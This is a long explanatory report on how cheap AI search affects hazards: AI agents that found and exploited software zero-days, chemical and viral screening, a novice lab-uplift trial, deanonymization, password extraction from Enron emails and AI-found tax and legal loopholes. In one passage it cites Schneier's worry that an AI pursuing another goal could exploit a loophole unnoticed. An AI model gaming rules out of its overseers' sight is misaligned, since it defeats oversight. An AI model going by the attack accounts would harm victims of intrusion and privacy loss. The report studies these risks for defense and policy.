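The second case involved actual victims. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September Amazon's investigators came across a server that an attacker had left open to the public. It held a record of attacks on universities in East Asia. The attacker, who wrote in Chinese, gave AI agents a target and a goal and left them to choose the steps. One attempt failed after 16 hours, and another after the agents had tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. The agents then found an unknown flaw in a free medical imaging program and used it to break in. The attacker used the same flaw to break into a second university.

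Amazon calls the flaw a zero-day because it found no earlier mention of the flaw and no fix. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that CISA has since added the flaw to its catalogue and told US agencies to patch it. The program's maintainers have released a fix. The language of the instructions suggests that a Chinese speaker wrote them, but it doesn't show that a government was involved.

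This is close to what Ptacek predicted, since few expert attackers would have spent weeks studying a free medical imaging program. The agents tried whatever they could reach, regardless of its value, and this program happened to be on the university's network.

The evidence about governments is weaker. Google has seen groups linked to China and North Korea use AI to look for flaws, and one of them studied the software inside routers. This shows that they are interested, but not that they have attacked anyone with a zero-day that AI found.

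In other cases AI carried out an attack, but nobody has shown that it discovered the flaw. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that an AI agent used two zero-days to break into DIVD, a Dutch organization that helps others fix vulnerabilities. A person could have found both flaws and given them to the agent. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that someone tried to exploit newly found flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, four days before they became public. That attacker might have found the flaws independently, with or without AI, or learned of them from someone else.

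Attackers more often use AI on flaws that are already public. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that needed no human input to attack flaws that already had fixes. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that ransomware criminals, who approved the AI's steps themselves, targeted an estimated 62 organizations. These attackers don't need a better way to find flaws while so many known ones remain unpatched.

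Nobody has published a total for the losses caused by AI-found flaws, and the confirmed harm is small so far. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes a campaign in which an attacker used AI to pick out vulnerable machines in minutes, a job that would have taken people hundreds of hours. Most of the machines did not respond. Investigators confirmed that the attacker, working partly by hand, stole data from three systems and ran commands on 11 others, all through known flaws. Cisco's security researchers also distinguish discovering flaws from exploiting them in the subtitle of their review of the third quarter's vulnerabilities.

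The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but there is no sign yet that losses from newly found flaws rose nearly as fast. This is weak evidence that finding flaws was seldom the hard part, because victims may take months to notice a theft and investigators learn mostly about careless attackers. Amazon discovered the university attacks only because the attacker had left a server open.

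### What someone who knows of a flaw must do

A company that discovers a flaw in its own product often has no legal duty to tell anyone. Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of most products with software in them to report a flaw, but only if somebody is actively exploiting it. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, including for products already on the market.

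Suppose a manufacturer finds a serious flaw in a camera in January and puts off the repair. The Act doesn't require a report at that point, but if the manufacturer learns in March that criminals are using the flaw, it has 24 hours to send the warning.

The Act's rules on repair take effect on December 11, 2027. Sistany reads them as a duty to have and follow a procedure for handling flaws, not a duty to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. Under the Act's first annex, products should also go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to the manufacturer's assessment of the risks, which suggests a stricter reading. Regulators and courts will have to decide how far this allows manufacturers to delay repairs.

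A compliance specialist told Sistany that the reporting rule should already encourage early repair, because a company that fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it never has to send the warning. Sistany agrees that companies have this incentive, but thinks it mainly changes the order of repairs. A company with too few engineers will start with the flaws that outsiders are most likely to find and leave the deeper ones for later.

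If companies had to report or repair a flaw as soon as they knew of it, they could avoid the duty by not looking for flaws. Regulators could not easily tell whether a company had found few flaws because its product was good or because it had stopped searching.

CISA has found a way around this problem for US federal civilian agencies. On June 10, 2026, it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for repairing flaws in the systems those agencies run. The deadline depends on four things:

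- whether outsiders can reach the system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack
- how much control the attacker would gain

Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days. They have longer for less urgent flaws, and the least urgent can wait until the system's next major upgrade. The time limit starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or when the agency records it on one of its own systems, whichever comes first. An agency can therefore have to fix a flaw that nobody has exploited.

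CISA can enforce this because it had already required agencies to report the flaws on their systems, in most cases automatically. If an agency stopped looking for flaws, CISA would notice. No regulator receives a similar record from software companies, and Sistany thinks such a record would have to exist before a law could impose the same duty on those companies. The directive also tells agencies to review their contracts, which may lead them to demand faster repairs from suppliers.

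The Act applies to manufacturers and the directive applies to agencies, so neither covers an outsider who finds a flaw in someone else's product. A researcher may still report the flaw out of professional duty or for a reward.

### Devices that will never be updated

All of these deadlines depend on somebody being able to fix the flaw. Xiao and colleagues point out that published flaws have historically done the most harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch. A factory may be able to stop its control system only on fixed maintenance days, and the owner of a medical device may have to wait for the manufacturer because nobody else can change its software.

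When a manufacturer goes out of business or ends support for a product, it stops fixing flaws, but people can keep finding them. Suppose a router had ten known flaws when support ended, and the manufacturer had fixed all of them. If an automated search then finds 40 more, the share of known flaws that have been fixed falls from 100% to 20%. The router hasn't changed, but its owners are in more danger because attackers may now know how to get in.

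Publishing a flaw in a device like this can't lead to a fix, but it can warn the owners, who may be able to disconnect the device from the internet, put a filter in front of it or buy a new one. Many owners will never see the warning, and some can't afford a replacement, so an attacker who reads about the flaw can still use it against their devices.

CISA's directive lets an agency move a flaw into a less urgent group by taking the system off the internet. This is often the best protection available for an old machine, but the flaw is still there for anyone who gets into the same internal network. The agency doesn't have to fix a flaw in the lowest group until the next major upgrade, and some machines will never have one.

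## Chemistry and biology: how far a predicted hazard is from a real one

The first nerve agents came out of a search for insecticides. In 1936, Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made a compound that killed insects very well but was far too poisonous to people to use on crops. Schrader found this out when traces in the laboratory made him and an assistant ill. The German army took over the work and kept it secret. In the early 1950s, British chemists looking for pesticides came across a second family of nerve agents.

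These chemists found weapons without looking for them because insects' nerves and ours work in similar ways, so a search for insect poisons easily turns up human ones. But the German compound did not go into factory production until 1942, about six years after Schrader made it, even though the state could draw on a large chemical industry. The thousands of suspected poisons that software can now list in an afternoon are only predictions.

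### Screening chemicals already in use

Most people who search for toxic chemicals want to protect the public from them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of more than 84,000 chemicals that companies make or process in the country. It grows by 500 to 1,000 a year, according to Arnold's *ToxCast™ Wants You* (2015), and scientists have little or no toxicity data on most of the entries. The reason, according to Haynes's *ToxCast on Target* (2010), is that a full set of regulatory tests for a single chemical can cost millions of dollars and use thousands of animals. At $2 million each, testing the whole inventory would cost $168 billion.

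In 2007, the EPA launched ToxCast, which uses the robots and miniature tests of drug screening. A drug company usually looks for chemicals that act on one target, whereas ToxCast runs each chemical through hundreds of tests to see what it disturbs. *In Vitro Screening of Environmental Chemicals for Targeted Testing Prioritization* (Judson, Houck and colleagues, 2009) describes the first phase, which put 309 chemicals through 467 tests, or about 144,000 combinations. Most of the chemicals were active ingredients of pesticides. *Developmental Effects of the ToxCast™ Phase I and Phase II Chemicals* notes that these made a good starting point because scientists had already tested most of them on animals and could compare the ToxCast results with the slower animal results.

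Some of the chemicals disturbed no biological pathways, while others disturbed dozens. Those that disturbed more pathways at low concentrations tended to harm animals at lower doses. The programme then grew to more than 700 measurements on thousands of chemicals, according to *Toxicity Testing in the 21st Century Beyond Environmental Chemicals*. *Improving the Human Hazard Characterization of Chemicals* (Tice, Austin and colleagues, 2013) describes a wider partnership, Tox21, which the EPA formed with research groups at the National Institutes of Health in 2008. The Food and Drug Administration joined in 2010.

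It is much easier to find a trend across hundreds of chemicals than to judge any one of them reliably. In 2012, the toxicologist Russell Thomas and colleagues applied many statistical methods to ToxCast's first-phase results and found that the results were of limited use for predicting particular kinds of harm in animals. Cells in a dish have no liver to break a chemical down or turn it into something more harmful, and a short test can't show the effects of years of exposure. Animals are also an imperfect guide to people. To help with this, six drug companies gave ToxCast some of their compounds along with the results of tests in people, which scientists can rarely collect for industrial chemicals.

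A test that predicts harm only modestly well can still help a regulator decide which chemicals to examine first. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 untested chemicals are harmful, and a quick test flags 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. It flags 400 harmful chemicals and 1,900 harmless ones. Banning all 2,300 would be a mistake for about five out of six of them. But if the regulator ran the full set of tests on those 2,300, it would find 400 of the 500 hazards for less than a quarter of the cost of fully testing all 10,000. It would miss the other 100 unless it also ran the full tests on chemicals that the quick test hadn't flagged.

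The EPA has mostly used ToxCast to decide which chemicals to examine first. It has gone further with chemicals that mimic the hormone oestrogen, where scientists understand the biology well. In 2015, it announced that it would accept a model built on ToxCast tests in place of three older screening tests, one of which uses animals. In *Tox21 to Date*, Betts (2013) quotes Tice's hope that Tox21 may eventually protect people from many more harmful chemicals than existing methods can. Screening alone doesn't do that, because a flagged chemical stays on the market until somebody confirms the danger and a manufacturer or regulator acts.

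### Forty thousand predicted poisons

In 2021, the organizers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, to speak about how people might misuse AI in its field. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the company prepared by having its software, which normally steered away from toxic molecules, look for them instead. In under six hours, the software listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details.

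The list included known chemical-warfare agents, which suggests that the software was searching in the right area. It also included new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity, but nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates it then produces, but not whether any particular new molecule is toxic.

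Protein design gives some idea of how often such predictions hold up. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described proteins that Claude models had designed to attach to chosen targets, as many modern drugs do. When laboratories made the proteins, between 22% and 35% of them worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Even at the highest rate, about two-thirds of the designs failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms did the physical testing, which still takes weeks. These rates don't apply to toxic molecules, and nobody could measure the hit rate of the 2022 list without making the poisons.

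Some critics thought the alarm was misplaced. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable, since the world already has enough chemical agents. A new molecule wouldn't solve the problems that usually stop people who want to poison others: obtaining the ingredients, making the substance without killing themselves, keeping it from breaking down and exposing other people to it.

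Urbina and his co-authors pointed out that many companies make molecules to order, and that this business is poorly regulated, "with few if any checks" to stop someone from obtaining a new and extremely toxic agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has discovered yet. But the ban works only if somebody notices a suspicious order, which is harder when the molecule is new.

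Both sides therefore treat manufacture as the main barrier but disagree about how strong it is. A computer search can't settle that disagreement, so evidence about what suppliers check and how often they refuse customers would be more useful than a longer list of molecules.

### New viruses in old data

Biologists who sequence samples from animals, plants or soil often pick up viral genetic material by accident. *Bioinformatics Goes Viral* explains that public archives are rich in viral sequences for this reason. According to *The International Virus Bioinformatics Meeting 2023*, researchers built up more than 30 million billion letters of public sequence data over 15 years, at an estimated cost of $3.6 billion to $14.9 billion. *Managing the deluge of newly discovered plant viruses and viroids* notes that most virology laboratories could not afford the computing power to search it all.

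In 2022, Robert Edgar, Artem Babaian and colleagues published Serratus, a system that spreads the search over thousands of rented processors. It looks for a single gene typical of RNA viruses, which store their genes in RNA instead of DNA. Its designers reported that it could process more than a million datasets a day for less than a cent each. At that rate, the 7.4 million datasets that Babaian's group searched would take about a week and cost less than $74,000.

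The search found about 100,000 new RNA viruses, according to *A National Catalogue of Viruses Associated with Indigenous Species*. It cost less than a dollar per virus, but only because other people had already paid billions for the data. Many of them were not studying viruses. For example, data from a study of how a New Zealand daisy controls its flowering contained signs of viruses that nobody had described.

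A hit means that the sample contained the gene. It doesn't show whether the virus could make anyone ill, or which species it infects, since an animal sample may include the animal's last meal. Most of the new viruses probably infect something other than people. Answering either question takes laboratory work on one virus at a time, and plant scientists already have more new viruses than they can study or assess for risk. When a virus turns up in sick plants or animals, researchers can still use the database to check where it has appeared before and get hints about its hosts. Scientists disagree about whether to go further and collect and grow potentially dangerous viruses from the wild.

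### An enzyme with two discoverers

Serratus finds only what its designers set it to look for. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found something in genetic data that nobody had specified in advance. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a previously uncharacterized set of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, and says the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work for one agent.

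The system resembles CRISPR, a repeating pattern in bacterial DNA that biologists first noticed as an oddity and later developed into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes do.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). It had been sharing its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on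 users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

If people steered the agents toward these enzymes, the 21-hour figure excludes an important part of the search, and the same may be true of the figure for the Navier–Stokes proof. Otherwise, two groups found the same obscure system independently, which suggests that rediscovery may be common in biology too.

In either case, the slow laboratory work still has to be done. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists do all the work in its laboratory, which doesn't handle pathogens that can infect people. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers elsewhere use AI a great deal but that it helps them less at the laboratory bench.

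### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangers before filling it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by Microsoft researchers and their partners, reports that thousands of AI-designed variants got past the screening software then in use. The team worked with the software's providers to repair it. In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows whether the resulting proteins would do harm.

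This is the closest parallel in biology to finding and patching a software flaw. The researchers looked for the weakness before any public sign that an attacker had used it, and a software update removed most of it. But the update improved screening while leaving the underlying hazard unchanged, and it protects people only where companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening is still voluntary, standards differ between providers, and no universal rule requires companies to screen every order to the same level.

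### Novices in the laboratory

Much of the concern about AI and biology comes from written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used AI beat those who didn't on seven of eight sets of tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

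The largest public trial of hands-on work had a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory, working on five tasks that modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques, the models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

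The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. The table compares that share with what people had expected and adds the results for one of the tasks, growing cells.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
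| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success rate, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely for the models and novices in the trial.

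People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Even so, their opinion of AI's usefulness fell during the trial, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The YouTube rating fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written advice can't convey practical skill, since a video at least shows the hand movements. The cell-growing results fit it less well. The researchers had expected that task to be hard because it relies on skill that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

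A later analysis suggests that lack of skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 77 people with AI had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original data had suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials, which made the success rate look like 21%. The models had often given wrong advice on a step that people do entirely on a computer.

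The 41% may overstate how easy the practical part was, because people who settled on a sound plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, better models can remove the part of the barrier that comes from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better than the older models did. They think repeating the trial with newer models could show a larger effect.

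The trial was also easier than a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let people do them separately. Someone working alone would have to find a laboratory, get the materials and make every stage work in sequence. But the trial tested only novices, and AI may help trained biologists more.

### Protection without a patch

Nobody can change the human nervous system so that a certain poison no longer affects it, the way a programmer patches a flaw in software. Protection against most chemical and biological hazards therefore has to come from something other than fixing the vulnerability.

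Toxicity screening can lead a regulator to ban a harmful chemical that is already on the market, or a manufacturer to replace it. But chemicals that last for decades in soil or water will go on doing harm after the ban.

Governments and suppliers can guard against deliberate misuse by controlling the things an attacker needs, such as ingredients, equipment and made-to-order molecules or DNA. These controls don't have to cover every predicted hazard, because an attacker still needs physical supplies to use one. Urbina and his co-authors also proposed a hotline for reporting people who seem to be developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine, and better ethical training for scientists, who often haven't considered that others might misuse their work.

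Developing a treatment takes much longer than finding a new hazard, so it is more efficient to prepare for whole groups of hazards than for each one separately. A drug that counteracts the way a family of poisons acts on the body may also work against members nobody has found yet. Clean indoor air and good masks reduce the spread of airborne viruses, including those nobody has sequenced.

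## Private records and legal rules: searches nobody would have paid for

Some hazards, such as an arrest record in a courthouse, a password in an old email or a gap between two tax rules, are visible to anyone with access. Until recently, though, few people would have paid to go through all the surrounding material to find them.

### Records that nobody gathered

In 1979, a CBS news correspondent and a journalists' group sued for the FBI's criminal records on the Medico family. A state crime commission had said that organized crime figures dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released each brother's file after he died but withheld the file of Charles Medico, the last one living. The reporters asked only for matters of public record, so in principle they could have collected the same facts from courts and police stations.

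In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the request. The FBI had compiled the file from local, state and federal sources, and the Court held that a private citizen has a strong interest in the "practical obscurity" of such a file. Information can be public and still be obscure in practice, as the Reporters Committee explains. The Court described these files as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information", according to Department of Justice guidance on the ruling.

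The ruling limits what the government hands out, but only the search cost stops people from gathering the records themselves. Suppose a man's records are spread over 40 offices, and visiting each one takes two hours of work at $25 an hour. A curious neighbour won't spend $2,000, but if the offices put their files online and a program can read them all for $2, the neighbour might. The man has lost his privacy, even though every record was already public.

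In March 2025, the US government released 83,741 scanned pages of files on President Kennedy's assassination, some of which contained people's social security numbers. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the economics of attacks, had a language model read the scans. It picked out 767 possible numbers, of which 708 were real. Conventional software found only 142, because it often misread the scans or lost the context that showed what a number was.

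### Half a million emails

The paper's main test of this kind used half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees. A conventional keyword and pattern-matching tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision (the share of flagged items that were real) just under 70%. A language model found over 600 passwords with a precision above 95%, and cost roughly $60 to $100.

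The model therefore cost at least 40 times as much and found about twice as many passwords. Carlini and colleagues calculate that it was better value if each password was worth more than 40 cents. Their calculation leaves out the cost of having a person weed out false alarms. Including it would favor the model, which raised far fewer of them.

People emailed passwords more freely in 2001 than they do now, so the totals are a poor estimate of what a modern inbox contains. The comparison between the tools is more useful, especially for other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords as in English, while the language model found almost as many. Passwords in those languages had been harder to find only because nobody had built good tools to search for them.

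A language model can infer secrets that nobody states outright, which a keyword search would miss. The researchers gave a model each employee's emails, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. One man discussed groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another, and the model correctly inferred that he was having an affair with the second woman, a coworker. Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

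If the search cost $3,000, it cost $20 per employee. Few people would pay $20 to look through a stranger's mail for a secret that probably isn't there. If the price fell 13-fold a year, as it has for benchmark scores, the same reading would cost about 12 cents per employee after two years, and finding one damaging secret among 150 people would cost about $18. The price may fall more slowly for this task, but the paper gives one example of a steep drop: a small model found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of its launch price.

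In another test, a model looked through a million images from a public collection and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. At about a cent an image, the search cost around $10,000, or more than $800 for each sensitive image it found.

### Names behind pseudonyms

Many people write online under a made-up name and assume nobody will bother to identify them. Skilled investigators could often do so from the jobs, places and interests a person mentions, but their time was too expensive to spend on ordinary users. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, conclude that this practical obscurity "no longer holds". They think models do the same work much more cheaply, not that models find anything a good investigator would miss.

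Researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose names were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, an AI agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details removed. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the scientists had criticized colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and that it had advised them not to share identifying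 details if they wanted to stay anonymous.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews. They also generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people so they could check every answer.

| Study | Whose text | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles | 226 (67%) |
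| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 (25%) |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews based on real people | 47–48% for the best models |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 real interviews | 43 (3.4%) |

The highest rates come from people who had already published a lot about themselves, so none of these figures measure the risk to an average user. The matches in the real interviews are also less certain, because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each match was correct.

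People who write more are much easier to match to their other writing. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match users across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Most of these tests also leave out a common source of error, which is that the person may not be in the database at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that allows for this:

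precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

Here π is the share of accounts whose owners are in the database. The search names the right person for a share t of those accounts and the wrong person for a share w. It also names someone, always wrongly, for a share f of the accounts whose owners aren't in the database. Suppose t is 45% and w and f are each 0.5%. If every owner is in the database, 99% of the names are right. If only one owner in 100 is, precision falls to 47%, so more than half of the names are wrong.

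A searcher can avoid most of these errors by naming only the surest matches. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a model could be right in 90% of the matches it named and still find about 9% of the accounts that had one.

Removing names from a text does little to prevent identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. At least one model still identified 85% of them, since a job, a project and a date can identify someone without any name. Two of the five best configurations used open-weight models, so a company that blocks such requests on its own service can't prevent them elsewhere. And no one can reliably withdraw text that others have already copied.

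### Loopholes as vulnerabilities

People can search rules the same way they search records. Schneier on Security's *The Coming AI Hackers*, which presents a 2021 argument by Bruce Schneier, defines hacking as finding something that a system allows but its creators did not intend or anticipate. By that definition, a tax loophole is a vulnerability and a tax avoidance strategy is an exploit. Financial markets and legislation can have vulnerabilities too.

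Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes two ways Schneier thought AI might find loopholes. Someone might give an AI all the world's tax codes and ask for the most profitable loopholes. Or an AI working toward some other goal might use a loophole without anyone noticing. The second possibility worried him more. He called such systems science fiction at the time, but "not stupid science fiction".

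*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) has since tested the first possibility, using 36 known US tax-minimization strategies. For each one, the researchers gave two 2024 models the relevant law, a taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. An expert judged that 18 of the 72 answers would work. One appeared to be new, as the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions or official documents.

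In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) looked for legal flaws that could disrupt a government. They define a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw that takes effect without a lawsuit, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to fix. Their main example is a clause in Australia's constitution that had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, people realized that several members were dual citizens, some under foreign laws they hadn't known applied to them. The discovery forced out the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and caused about 18 months of disruption.

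To test models safely, lawyers planted subtle flaws in copies of real legislation. The best of six models found the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be close to zero. Shortening the laws to fit the models probably made the test easier than a real search. But the test may also have been harder in one respect, because each case had only one right answer and a real legal system may contain many flaws.

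Those models are now well over a year old. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes a German project that used newer models and reported finding "a substantial number" of previously unrecorded flaws in German law. The researchers published only the flaws they thought would not cause serious harm. The hit rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts, but the result suggests that the low scores of 2025 are out of date.

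### Why a loophole has no exact check

No program can verify a loophole the way Lean verifies a proof, because whether a loophole works depends on what a court would decide. According to the German paper, courts deal with most such flaws through interpretation. A judge may decide that a strategy follows the words of a statute but defeats its purpose, and another judge may disagree.

Asking an expert is slow and expensive. Many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert time to write up and verify each of their 36 known strategies. At $1,000 an hour, that comes to at least $324,000. Three leading AI models were poor substitutes, since their grades for the generated strategies correlated only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's. As in drug screening, generating more candidates helps little when the check is that weak.

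The taxpayer also needs less certainty than the government does. Under US law, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy can avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis", even if it turns out to be incorrect. Taxpayers use many strategies that would fail in court, hoping that nobody will audit them. A search for arguable strategies therefore finds more than a search for correct ones, and the tax agency has to deal with both.

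Translating the law into a formal language allows a more exact check. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) does this so that a planning program can look for profitable sequences of legal steps before taxpayers find them. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) also suggests that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do, and draws on tools computer scientists use to verify software. But the planning program checks a strategy against the translation, which takes a lot of work to produce and may differ from a judge's reading of the law.

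Legal loopholes are also slow to fix. A software company can send out a fix within days, but changing a statute usually means passing a bill, and the people who profit from the loophole can lobby against it. Australia held by-elections to replace the members it had lost, which ended the crisis but left the clause unchanged. A court can sometimes close a loophole sooner by interpreting the law against it, but only after somebody brings a case.

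In the meantime, publicity can spread the use of the loophole. The US tax agency, the IRS, publishes a list of abusive schemes but omits the details needed to carry them out.

### Searching records for wrongdoing

Practical obscurity also protects people who have done something wrong. The reporters who wanted Charles Medico's file were investigating possible corruption in defence contracts, and the ruling that protected his privacy made their work harder.

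Carlini and colleagues gave a model 680 recordings of Enron's business calls and meetings, about 23 hours in all, and asked it to find incriminating material. The model identified three discussions that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which a caller asked staff at a power plant to invent a reason for shutting it down. The search cost up to $15. Paying a person $30 an hour to listen to everything once would have cost nearly $700.

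Enron had collapsed more than twenty years earlier, so this search didn't stop a fraud. The model found three incriminating recordings, but the researchers had no complete list, so they couldn't tell how many it missed. But at $15, an auditor could afford to search every recording instead of a small sample.

The same kind of search could be useful for other neglected records. Few people are paid to recheck old research papers, for example. If a model could look for impossible statistics at 10 cents a paper, checking a million papers would cost $100,000, plus experts' time to examine whatever it flagged. A similar search of public contracts might show that an official kept choosing companies owned by relatives.

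Blair-Stanek and colleagues want tax agencies to use their work in this way, and they have shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers. An agency that finds a loophole first can ask the legislature to close it before many people use it.

Investigators have one advantage over criminals in these searches, because auditors, regulators and courts can often lawfully get records that a criminal would have to steal. But investigators have to be more careful with false alarms, since acting on one may mean accusing an innocent person. The $15 bill for running the model on the Enron recordings doesn't include the work of confirming what the callers meant.

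## Whether to withhold a search or its results

The researchers who found flaws in German law published only those they thought would not cause serious harm. Some people would go further and not run certain searches at all, because an undiscovered hazard can't be leaked.

### The case for restraint

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as a bomb blueprint, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because a capable person may only need to learn that something is possible. Bostrom adds that people can create a hazard just by drawing attention to facts that are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces a "vast search task", and anyone who publicly ranks a country's weaknesses does part of that search for the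 attacker.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 ideas, only one of which would work, and investigating each costs $10,000. Finding the one that works by investigating them in random order would cost about $5 million on average. A public warning that narrows the list to ten cuts the average to $55,000. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give a real example of a warning that backfired, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

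If investigating an idea costs only $10, the attacker can investigate the whole list for $10,000 and hardly needs the warning. Cheap search therefore makes this kind of secrecy less useful, except where testing an idea still takes slow laboratory work.

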